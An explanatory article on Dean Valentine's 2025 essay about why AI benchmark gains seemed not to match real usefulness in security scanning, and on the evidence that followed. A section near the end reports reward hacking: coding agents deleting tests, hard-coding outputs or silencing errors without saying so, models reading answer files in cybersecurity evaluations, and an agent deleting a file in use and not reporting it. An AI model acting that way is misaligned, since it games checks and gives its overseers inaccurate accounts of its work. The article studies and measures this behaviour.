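# The 2025 post "Recent AI Model Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit" and what happened after it

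## What the post reported in March 2025, and how strong the evidence was

*Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* is an essay that Dean Valentine posted in March 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers who work on AI and its risks. Valentine, who writes there as "lc", co-founded ZeroPath, a San Francisco company that uses AI models to look for security flaws in software. He complained that the models' published test scores kept rising while their value to his company had barely increased since August 2024. A copy with a milder title, Valentine's *On Recent AI Model Progress* (2025), is on ZeroPath's blog, dated 24 March. According to Romero's *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit* (2025), the essay appeared on the blog first and then went viral on LessWrong.

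The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI models. Benchmarks can mislead. Sometimes the questions or answers get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate better models from worse ones. Goodhart's law is a further problem: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Valentine offered three explanations for the gap he saw, which apply only if the gap is real: the labs cheat, benchmarks don't measure usefulness, or training teaches models to look good.

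### ZeroPath and the models it tried

Valentine and three friends began the project in June 2024. They hoped to replace much of the work of human penetration testers, who search a system for exploitable flaws with its owner's permission. ZeroPath's *Our Team* lists a former Google security engineer and a former member of Tesla's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The founders could therefore judge reported flaws.

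Parts of the product first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Within the company's first three months, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team switched those parts to it. Valentine wrote that results on the company's new internal benchmark immediately started to saturate. The tool made fewer basic mistakes and got better at describing flaws and estimating their severity.

No later model repeated that jump. In October 2024 Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet without changing its name, and users began calling the upgrade "3.6". That is why the next version was called 3.7, as the programmer Willison (2025) explained in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* when the model was released in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also Anthropic's first reasoning model, meaning a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's "o-series" models, including o1 and o3, are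 also reasoning models.

Valentine said the October update improved results slightly and Claude 3.7 improved them even less. He reported that no other model the company tried, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference on its internal benchmarks or in its developers' ability to find new bugs. The scanner had improved a lot since August, but he attributed this to regular engineering.

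Public scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software projects, moved quite differently. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gave the scores before and after the October upgrade, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, repeated Anthropic's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Released | SWE-bench Verified | Effect Valentine reported |
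|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 33.4% | Large |
| October update ("3.6") | October 2024 | 49.0% | Minor bump |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 70.3% | Even smaller bump |

The public score rose by 15.6 points and then by 21.3, while the gains at ZeroPath shrank. Valentine was at first nervous about publishing this because it might reflect badly on his team. He went ahead after talking to other founders from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed ZeroPath. They worked on different problems in different industries, but most described the same cycle, in which a new model was announced, did well on benchmarks and then performed only moderately well in their own tests.

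### Finding flaws as a test of generality

Valentine argued that one company's experience was worth taking seriously because its work, pentesting real applications, was a good test of how far the models' skills generalised beyond narrow software engineering. Few labs, he thought, could have trained directly on such work, and he saw basically no public benchmark for security research. Existing tests either asked about isolated blocks of code or set "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model gets an explicit description of the challenge and must break into a web application of under a thousand lines. Neither format covers three parts of pentesting a real application: finding a way around a codebase too large for the model's context (the text it can take in at one time), inferring the application's security model (who should be able to do what), and understanding the implementation deeply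 enough to see where that security model breaks.

The test is also demanding because of false positives, which are reported flaws that are not real or that nobody can exploit. ZeroPath's *Towards Actual SAST Benchmarks* (2024) compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Most code contains no security flaw, so even a tool that rejects 99% of the spurious candidates will mostly report false alarms on a large new codebase. If a codebase has 10,000 suspicious-looking places and ten real flaws, such a tool raises about 100 false alarms alongside the ten. A model can therefore get noticeably better at spotting flaws and still give an engineer a list made up mostly of false alarms.

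The difficulty of ZeroPath's tasks makes them a weaker test of progress, though. Kwa and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group METR, proposed measuring models by their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. They estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. One commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that a human professional could do ZeroPath's tasks in anything close to an hour, and another thought an expert would need at least a few days to fully audit an unfamiliar codebase. Three eight-hour days is nearly five doublings beyond 50 minutes, so a model could double its horizon once or twice and still fail at the whole job. However, ZeroPath did split the job into smaller pieces, and the jump from GPT-4o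 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that the test could detect a better model.

### The correction

The sentence that states the finding has changed since publication. A commenter in the LessWrong thread quoted the original, in which the only exception was "a minor bump with 3.6 in October". The current version has "a minor bump with 3.6 and an even smaller bump with 3.7". Valentine announced the edit in the thread, explaining that he thought the original wording had exaggerated the company's difficulties with the newer models. He wrote that Claude 3.7 had been better but underwhelming, and a smaller leap than 3.6 and certainly than 3.5.

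The edit changes the account from one in which progress at ZeroPath stopped in October 2024 to one in which each new Sonnet helped, but by less each time. In another reply, Valentine said that 3.7 was by then the company's main working model, and that o3-mini and the other recent o-series models were strictly worse than 3.6 in that role. So the company had already adopted a model that was no improvement under the original wording. The switch does not prove a large gain, because Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* lists the model at the same price as its predecessors, so even a slight improvement would have justified it.

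Either version is much weaker than the title. In the body of the essay, Valentine claimed that the gains AI companies reported were "not reflective of economic usefulness or generality". His own data support a narrower claim, that between October 2024 and March 2025 new models gave one small company modest and shrinking help in finding security flaws, and OpenAI's reasoning models gave it no direct help. He relied on the other founders' anecdotes to extend this to AI progress in general. A commenter who ran evaluations at OpenAI replied that Valentine wrote "bullshit" but meant "narrow", because the evidence of large gains in mathematics and tightly scoped coding was overwhelming. Another commenter called o1-preview's ability to carry out mathematical derivations a step change.

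### What the missing scores could hide

Valentine did not publish the internal benchmark's scores or size, or say how often the team revised it. One commenter asked what percentages the models were getting and whether ZeroPath had upgraded the benchmark since Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to saturate it. If not, the shrinking gains might be ordinary saturation. The commenter drew a comparison with MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test on which progress since GPT-4 looks trivial because scores in the high 80s leave little room for improvement.

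A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a company tests models on 50 planted flaws, but mistakes in the answer key make five of them impossible to score, so the highest possible score is 45. A harder set of 200 flaws exists, but the company never uses it.

| Invented model | Found in the company's test (of 50) | Found in the harder set (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 20 |
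| B | 41 | 50 |
| C | 43 | 85 |
| D | 44 | 130 |

On its own test, the company sees gains of 17, two and one. On the harder set, the gains are 30, 35 and 45, so progress is speeding up. The company would be honest in reporting a big jump, a minor bump and a smaller bump, but it would be wrong about how the models are progressing.

ZeroPath did publish scores for a different test, which it adapted from a public collection of toy applications by XBOW, another AI security firm. ZeroPath removed many of the hints and added patched versions of the applications to catch false positives. On eight applications with flaws in their business logic or authentication, it reported a detection rate of 87.5%, or seven out of eight, so a better model could have found only one more. On 31 applications with conventional flaws, the detection rate was 80.0%, with 25.0% false positives. These figures compare ZeroPath's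 product with rival scanners, not one AI model with another, so they cannot show whether Claude 3.7 improved on Claude 3.5.

Saturation cannot explain everything Valentine reported. The second of his two measures, his developers' ability to find new bugs, could not saturate in the same way because real software still had plenty of undiscovered flaws. But this measure was an impression, and he gave no count of bugs found before and after each model change.

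### The harness and the o-series

The same commenter also worried about ZeroPath's harness (also called scaffolding), the software that companies put around a model to supply tools, context and instructions and to check its output. If ZeroPath had tuned its harness to an older model and then plugged each new model into it, the older model would set what the commenter called an unnaturally high baseline. Reusing a harness this way makes sense for a business, because rebuilding one is tedious, but it biases the comparison against newer models.

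Valentine's own account strengthens this objection. He wrote that months of regular engineering had greatly improved the scanner. Some of that work presumably compensated for weaknesses in the models of the day, so a new model without those weaknesses would improve the scanner less. He had considered that his architecture might be at fault, and the other founders' stories reassured him. But those founders were also building products around existing models, so their harnesses could have had the same bias. Public scores also depend on harnesses, and Anthropic attached a note on scaffolding to its SWE-bench result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

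The most likely flaw in ZeroPath's verdict on the o-series is poor elicitation, meaning that the models were not prompted and equipped well enough to show what they could do. A commenter in the thread who found the results unsurprising argued that o1 was quite a bad agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools) without specialised scaffolding and only marginal with it. The commenter also considered o3-mini generally worse than o1 as an agent and Anthropic's models better than their rivals at practical coding, and said that agent benchmarks mostly showed the same ranking. If so, ZeroPath's experience contradicted the headline scores in mathematics and competition programming more than it contradicted the agent benchmarks, which were the relevant tests.

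The defence works less well for Claude 3.7. Another commenter reported that 3.7 beat 3.6, but that the only benefit of turning on extended thinking was that the written-out reasoning helped the team debug its prompts. Anthropic had said that prompting worked similarly in both modes, and that it had optimised its reasoning models somewhat less for competition problems and more for the tasks businesses use them for. So a company like ZeroPath had reason to expect more than a small improvement.

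### Whether the labs were trying

In another objection, a commenter suggested that AI companies invested far less in security skills than in coding, because security was less commercially interesting and carried a risk of misuse. Most of the previous year's progress had come from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model for particular uses, and this often improves only the domain it targets.

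Anthropic later confirmed the premise for its own models. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes Claude's ability to find and exploit flaws as a by-product of building generally useful assistants. The company then assigned a small research team to security for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025. With ten attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge in Cybench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 35.9% and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%. Both general improvements and the dedicated security work contributed to the rise, and Anthropic did not separate their effects. Valentine also thought that tests like Cybench missed the hard parts.

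This objection explains his observation without refuting it. He had chosen security because it was not one of the labs' main targets. If security skills lagged because the models had not been trained specifically for them, then the gains elsewhere were not generalising very far. The objection does undercut any inference that the models had hit a limit.

### Other people's experience

The best corroboration came from a commenter in the thread who also worked on application security pentesting and reported seeing the same thing. The commenter's team had put major effort into an evaluation modelled on CWE-Bench-Java, a research benchmark of flaws in Java code, and was reasonably sure of its measurements. To limit false positives, the team required the model to supply a file, a line and a triggering input for every flaw it claimed. A separate program then checked that execution reached that line.

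This practitioner only partly agreed with Valentine, calling Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all "big releases" and saying that the other models had not helped. That supports Valentine's view of OpenAI's models but contradicts his view that the value of Anthropic's was shrinking. The practitioner also admitted that the team had not seriously optimised its prompts for the o-series and was still debating whether the models or the elicitation was at fault.

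A commenter from a market research and consulting firm reported the opposite experience. Over roughly six months, about the period in which Valentine saw little change, the firm went from giving staff an hour's training on free tools to thinking that AI could automate around half of its work, for $50 per person per month. Asked what "automate" meant, the consultant said that mostly people worked faster, though the models could do some tasks from end to end. Getting up to speed on publicly available information took 50 to 90% less time, and finding and contacting the right people took perhaps 30% less.

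These are one firm's estimates, and some of the gain surely came from staff learning to use existing tools. They are still evidence against Valentine's broad claim about economic usefulness, but not against his claim about security. The security claim is different because an unattended scanner passes its mistakes straight to the customer, while a consultant can read a summary and correct it.

### The plateau and the untested model

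After Valentine's clarifications, a commenter in the thread summarized his position, saying that the models were still improving but more slowly than the benchmarks suggested. The commenter asked whether progress would reach the level of a human professional or flatten out first. Valentine answered that it would flatten out first. He thought this was true of ZeroPath's product compared with human pentesters, and of the individual steps of the analysis. The tool's one advantage over people was that it could cover more by running many inspections in parallel.

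He immediately qualified the answer by saying that the models made errors he would not expect of a professional, but that he had not hired pentesters to do the same tasks for comparison. The forecast therefore rested on three releases in about eight months, with no published scores and no measured human level to compare them with. The forecast is the weakest part of his case, and a later reply in the same thread reported a complete change.

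The commenter also asked about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released as a preview in February 2025. Valentine had not tried it because it cost too much to deploy, even for limited parts of the product. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) gave the launch price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). That was 25 times the input price of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ten times its output price. Another commenter urged him to run the benchmark anyway, saying that a single result would cost only a few hundred dollars and would show how much ZeroPath was losing by using smaller models. Leaving out GPT-4.5 was reasonable for a business choosing what to deploy, but it left a gap in the post's evidence about recent AI progress, as did the absence of o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released.

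## Cheating, poor tests or models that want to look good

Valentine's three explanations can all be true at once. Cheating by the labs, he guessed, was true "in part but not in whole".

### Cheating by the labs

Valentine argued that the labs had both motive and opportunity to cheat. High scores bring a lab investment, recruits and prestige, and he thought the labs' founders saw themselves as competing for control of the future. He saw little legal risk, writing that nobody had ever been sued or convicted for training a model on a test and then publishing its score, and that a lab could always answer that the model really did get that score. He also wrote that every benchmark OpenAI and Anthropic had published alongside a release had a public test set. The only exception he could think of was ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark that keeps some of its questions semi-private, and he knew of no publicised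 result on it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He offered no evidence of actual fraud.

An employee of Google DeepMind replied that the company had several safeguards to keep test material out of its training data. The employee had looked into an allegation from the previous year, made after someone detected a canary string (unique text that benchmark creators put in their files so that developers can filter them out). The safeguards could still fail because papers and blog posts sometimes reproduce benchmark questions without marking them. The employee was confident that any contamination was unintentional, but conceded that the company optimised for notable benchmarks and that some overfitting was likely, "especially with LMSys", a leaderboard later called LMArena and renamed Arena in January 2026.

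Other commenters thought fraud unlikely because secrets leak and the people involved would take a large personal risk. That is a good argument against a hidden scheme, but not against tuning that an employee will admit to on a public forum. Optimising for benchmarks is legal and needs no conspiracy, but like fraud it makes scores a worse measure of usefulness. The DeepMind concession therefore supports Valentine's case more than the accusation of fraud does.

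LMArena shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and ranks models by which answers people prefer. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. Later that month Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. Choosing the best of many private results inflates a score even if nobody trains on the test. If 27 variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by normally distributed chance errors, the top one will on average appear about two standard errors better than it is.

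### Kagi's private test

The thread's best evidence that cheating wasn't the whole explanation came from Kagi, a subscription search engine that tests AI models on questions it says are not online. One sample question asks for the capital of Finland, but tells the model to answer "Oslo" if the name begins with H. A commenter listed Kagi's scores for models without extended reasoning, as of 27 February 2025, and inferred that the test had at least 62 questions, because two scores on the leaderboard differed by only 1.61 points and one question can't be worth more than that. The last column is based on the assumption that there were exactly 62.

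| Model | Kagi score | Correct answers out of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 69.35% | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.23% | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 48.39% | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 43.55% | 27 |

If the scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between two models is √[(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))/n], where p₁ and p₂ are the scores and n is the number of questions. For the two Claude models, that is 8.9 points, or about five and a half questions. Claude 3.7's lead of six questions is about one standard error and could easily be luck. GPT-4.5's lead of 16 questions over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by luck.

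The calculation is rough. The models probably found many of the same questions hard, which would make the real errors smaller. Kagi also can't have scored every model on 62 questions, because Gemini 2.0 Pro's score of 60.78% doesn't match any whole number of answers out of 62.

Still, at least one new model, GPT-4.5, was much better at questions the labs had probably not trained on. Another commenter worried that the labs would get Kagi's questions through user data, and the first replied that they would get them without answers, which would hardly help. But Valentine never tried GPT-4.5. He judged the step from the October version of Claude to 3.7, and Kagi's test is too small to contradict him on that.

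GPT-4o also scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by three questions, although replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ZeroPath its biggest improvement. The difference may be chance, but these scores don't show the advantage ZeroPath saw. The commenter who raised Kagi preferred Valentine's second explanation, that benchmarks don't track usefulness.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

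Firmer evidence of contamination came in February 2026 and concerned SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose scores had risen sharply while ZeroPath's gains shrank. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting the scores. Each of the benchmark's 500 problems comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and the fix is accepted if the tests pass.

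OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns per problem to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these needed a parameter that the problem description didn't require, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

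This contamination isn't evidence of fraud, because the answers sit in public code, which many developers train on. In a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain rated the benchmark's contamination risk as high because its problems come from familiar open-source projects. OpenAI probed much later models than the ones Valentine used, so its findings can't show how much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% came from memory.

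Some of the tests were faulty too. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16.4% of the benchmark. Some tests required a detail, such as a function name, that the problem description never gave, and others checked for features it never mentioned. If all 82 problems were impossible to solve without prior knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that labels the benchmark "Flawed", cites the group's earlier and lower estimate of a 5–10% error rate.

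So the benchmark was close to saturation by 2026, but in February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was still well below the ceiling. Faulty tests of this kind would have made the model look worse than it was.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which announced the withdrawal, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with human supervision had found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers had found 249. Broken tasks must therefore have contributed at least 8 to 14 percentage points of the leading model's 80.3%, depending on which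 count is used. Some broken tasks had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass, while others required unstated details that a model could only guess or remember. The LessWrong comment *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable.

### Tests that miss usefulness

Valentine's second explanation doesn't depend on contamination. He compared benchmarks to Raven's progressive matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns. If all you know about a person is that they scored very high on it, you can expect them to do well at work, because among people the score correlates with higher earnings and better health. But people don't normally train for the test, and the human brain did not develop to pass it.

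The correlation between test scores and usefulness can fail for an AI system because its developer can train it for the test. Suppose a test score is g + t, where g is general ability and t is skill at that kind of test, and usefulness at a job is g + w, where w is skill at the job. Among people who haven't practised, t varies little, so a higher score mostly means a higher g and a better worker. A developer, however, can raise t directly by training a model on similar problems. If the score goes up by 20 points, 15 from t and five from g, usefulness goes up by only five.

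Valentine thought that almost all benchmarks looked like standardised tests, in which a model can read and solve each problem in a few hundred tokens. That fits Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, better than SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to search a real codebase. But Brand and Denain found that SWE-bench Verified was limited by its focus on simple bug fixes.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) directly tested the link between score and usefulness, and included Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the automated tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those. After METR adjusted for this strictness,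 the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, and the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under human review.

That is good evidence that the benchmark exaggerated how useful the models were at any given time. METR's results give less support to Valentine's complaint, which was about progress. Scores under human review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. From the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share of problems with an acceptable fix increased a lot, though maintainers also found more fixes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. METR cautioned that the models, unlike human developers, had one attempt and no feedback,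 and that better prompting could probably fix many of the faults.

A commenter who worked on a coding agent called Codebuff suggested why ZeroPath might not have benefited from a real improvement in the models. The commenter wrote that much of the gain on SWE-bench came from models getting better at using tools to find the relevant code, and that newer models were only somewhat smarter when given the same context. If ZeroPath's software already chose which code the model saw, the company would have gained little from that skill. Valentine didn't describe the software in enough detail to show whether it did.

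The OpenAI evaluation worker who proposed the word "narrow" had accepted part of the criticism, writing that public evidence of improvement was weaker for broad or fuzzy tasks than for mathematics and coding. The worker called how far the narrow gains generalised "a very important question". Other commenters explained the narrowness by how labs trained their models. One wrote that post-training was good at improving "things under the lamppost", so progress looked illusory to anyone who cared about other things. Another thought that training on an evaluation did make models better at what it tested, and that these gains outweighed those from making models bigger.

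This account fits the early 2025 evidence better than fraud does, because it explains why mathematicians and programmers reported large gains while Valentine reported small ones. On this account, the scores themselves weren't "bullshit", and the mistake was to read a gain on one kind of task as a gain on all of them.

### Models trained to sound smart

The third explanation came from ZeroPath's product. Security engineers at large companies already have more known problems than they can fix, so they want alerts only about flaws in software that is running and preferably reachable from the internet. Valentine found that models only sporadically followed the instruction to report just those flaws. Almost every public model would call a database query "dangerous" because the program built it by joining pieces of text. Building a query this way is a serious flaw if an attacker controls one of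 the pieces, but harmless if the programmer wrote them all.

The models did describe such findings as "potential" problems. Valentine guessed that training on live conversations had taught them to sound smart, and that pointing out a possible problem sounds smarter than confirming that the code is fine. He reported no test of this. A model may also report a problem because it has no information about where the text comes from or whether the service is online, in which case "potential" is accurate.

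Whatever the cause, the habit does more damage in an automated system than in a chat, where a programmer can dismiss a doubtful warning in seconds. In a scanner, the output of one call to a model might be that an attacker could perhaps control an input. The next call might rate the flaw as severe on that assumption, and a third might produce a report that leaves out the uncertainty. The founder of a start-up in another industry described a related problem in the thread. The company's customer-facing system almost never indicated that it lacked information, and the founder was considering abandoning the project.

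Commenters suggested several remedies:

- **Proof of each finding.** The security practitioner's check that execution reached the suspect line removes only some false alarms, because an attacker may still be unable to exploit that line.
- **A second pass.** One commenter recommended generating a long list and then having a separate model or prompt remove anything that was merely possible. Another told the model to list every mistake and then decide which were worth raising, which "gets to sound doubly smart". Both depend on the model judging better than it reports.
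- **Permission to give up.** One team literally told its models to "give up" under certain conditions and found this effective.

Valentine expected workarounds like these to appear and thought it would be a mistake to stop there. He worried that a smarter model with the same habit might only make its errors harder to detect.

### Models that game their tasks

Several users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it cheated. One wrote that almost every time they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it cheated by replacing a function with a constant to improve performance, deleting test cases or silencing errors, and that it never mentioned this in its summary. Another commenter replied that Anthropic had disclosed such "special casing" when it released the model, but had described it as rarer than it seemed to be. Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means satisfying the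 measure of success without doing the task. A third commenter thought, with low confidence, that 3.7 was a better model whose reward hacking made it less useful. Reward hacking could partly explain why the improvement at ZeroPath was small, although Valentine didn't report it himself.

Reward hacking can also inflate benchmark scores without any dishonesty by the lab. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time honestly. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers in the testing system's files. The strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but in four models a warning increased it.

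The UK government's AI Security Institute found lower rates in its own cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. CyberScoop reported that cheating was unrelated to a model's capability and that the researchers blamed training techniques.

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The test covers ordinary tasks, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines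 rates from Gray Swan's page with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
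| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best of these models rarely cheat on this test. One user had the impression that Claude 3.7 cheated "almost every time", but did not measure the rate. The test also doesn't count speculative security warnings, which were what Valentine complained about. Cheating rates vary widely even within one company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so a business can't infer how a model will behave from who developed it.

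## What AI tools found in real software from 2025 to 2026

Valentine judged new models by the security flaws they helped his company find. Over the next 20 months, AI tools faced a similar public test, as companies used them to search widely used software for security flaws and the software's maintainers decided which findings were real.

### XBOW's rank on HackerOne

In mid-2025 XBOW's automated penetration tester reached the top rank on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, often for payment. A commenter in the LessWrong thread had read about the ranking in the newsletter *Import AI*. The commenter knew nothing about penetration testing but, because of Valentine's post, doubted that the tool was much use in practice.

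Someone, probably Valentine, replied that XBOW's publicity was a perfect example of "what I'm talking about". The leaderboard measured upvotes rather than money earned, and almost all of XBOW's bugs came from programmes that paid nothing, where it had no real competition.

The answer did not dispute that the bugs were real. But skilled people mostly look for bugs where they get paid, so programmes that don't pay probably have more easy bugs left. XBOW's rank was good evidence that its tool could find many bugs, but not that it could outdo professionals.

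### The curl project in autumn 2025

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. It has almost 180,000 lines of code and runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had often complained about "slop", meaning false, AI-generated vulnerability reports.

Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) describes how curl began to receive better reports. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team sent the first report in which AI seemed to have accurately found a security problem in curl. In mid-September the security researcher Joshua Rogers reported a flaw in curl's support for an old login method. Attackers couldn't reach the flaw, but only because the surrounding code was already broken. The project removed support for the method.

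Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 suspected issues, found mostly with ZeroPath. The list surprised Stenberg because the project already ran six other checking tools and fixed everything they flagged. The maintainers merged about 50 fixes from it. Rogers later sent two more lists, of 47 and 158 issues, and Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a rival security company, sent around 20, bringing the total to more than 400 suspected issues.

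Most of the bugs were small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables and memory leaks, one of which had gone unnoticed for over a decade. Some took more understanding to find. For example, the scanner found that curl's code for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, broke the protocol's rules. ZeroPath also read all of curl's code without building it. Traditional analysers need a working build, and curl can be built in so many combinations that they had barely checked some of the code.

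Stenberg called the new tools "more evolution than revolution". Curl releases normally included several hundred bug fixes, so another 50 did not change how the project worked. He added that he might be speaking too early.

In *Retrospective*, Rogers reported Stenberg's estimate that about 20% of ZeroPath's findings were false positives. If that rate held for the first list, out of 200 findings about 40 were false, 50 led to fixes, and the remaining 110 were issues the maintainers thought too minor to fix or did not quite agree with. That is much better than the stream of speculative warnings Valentine had described in March, although most of these findings were ordinary bugs, not security flaws.

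### Better models or a better scanner

Rogers had tested most of the AI scanners on the market and ranked ZeroPath first. He put DryRun Security second or third, although it could check only proposed changes, not a whole codebase. Ghost Security's scanner gave him only false positives on one web project, and the company seems to have withdrawn support for that kind of code after he complained. Rogers gave no scores for these products. Still, the vendors can all buy access to much the same models, so large differences between their products probably come from the software around the model.

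The curl fixes are therefore weak evidence about model progress. Valentine had credited engineering for his scanner's gains up to March 2025, and by September both the scanner and the available models had changed. ZeroPath (2025) reported that nearly 170 curl issues had been fixed by late October, but did not name the models involved. It did say that the scanner independently verified each potential issue before reporting it, a piece of engineering that probably helped.

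To separate the two causes, a company would have to run each model in each version of its scanner. Suppose an old scanner finds 10 flaws with an old model and 15 with a new one, while a new scanner finds 30 with the old model and 60 with the new one. A company that upgrades both finds six times as many flaws, but it can't assign a fixed share of the gain to the model, because the new model finds only five more flaws than the old one in the old scanner but 30 more in the new scanner. A company can therefore get little benefit from a model one year and much more from the same model the next, after upgrading its scanner.

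### The "Completely different" reply

A commenter later asked in the thread whether Valentine's "lived experience", a phrase from the post, had changed since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The reply began "Completely different" and used the word "crazy" to describe the vulnerabilities "we're finding" with OpenAI's newest Codex models, which are made for programming.

Valentine probably wrote the reply, since the question was about his experience and its author spoke for a team that looks for vulnerabilities. Other security practitioners also posted in the thread, so one of them may have written it. The reply came at least eight months after the post.

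If he wrote the reply, he had changed his mind about how much progress there had been and now credited the models for it. But the reply is even weaker evidence than the post, because it includes no count of flaws and no account of what else had changed at the company.

Another commenter gave some supporting evidence from Solana, a blockchain whose programs hold large sums of money. Large bug bounties and real attacks had both surged within a few weeks, and the commenter's friends who audited such programs agreed that AI models had become good enough to cause the surge.

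### Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 quickly found serious flaws without custom scaffolding or specialised prompts. *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026) quotes the passage. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that finding bugs used to take "fancy scaffolding", but people could now open Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex and simply ask for a crash. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and Claude Code is itself a harness, though a general-purpose one. If the account is right, models had taken over some of the work that security companies' own software used to do.

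Two months later the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly. It gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. Mozilla then released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found, according to *Firefox* (2026) by LWN, a news site about free software. Mozilla said it had found no category or complexity of flaw that people could find and the model couldn't. That contradicts Valentine's forecast that models would level off below human professionals, at least for finding flaws in source code.

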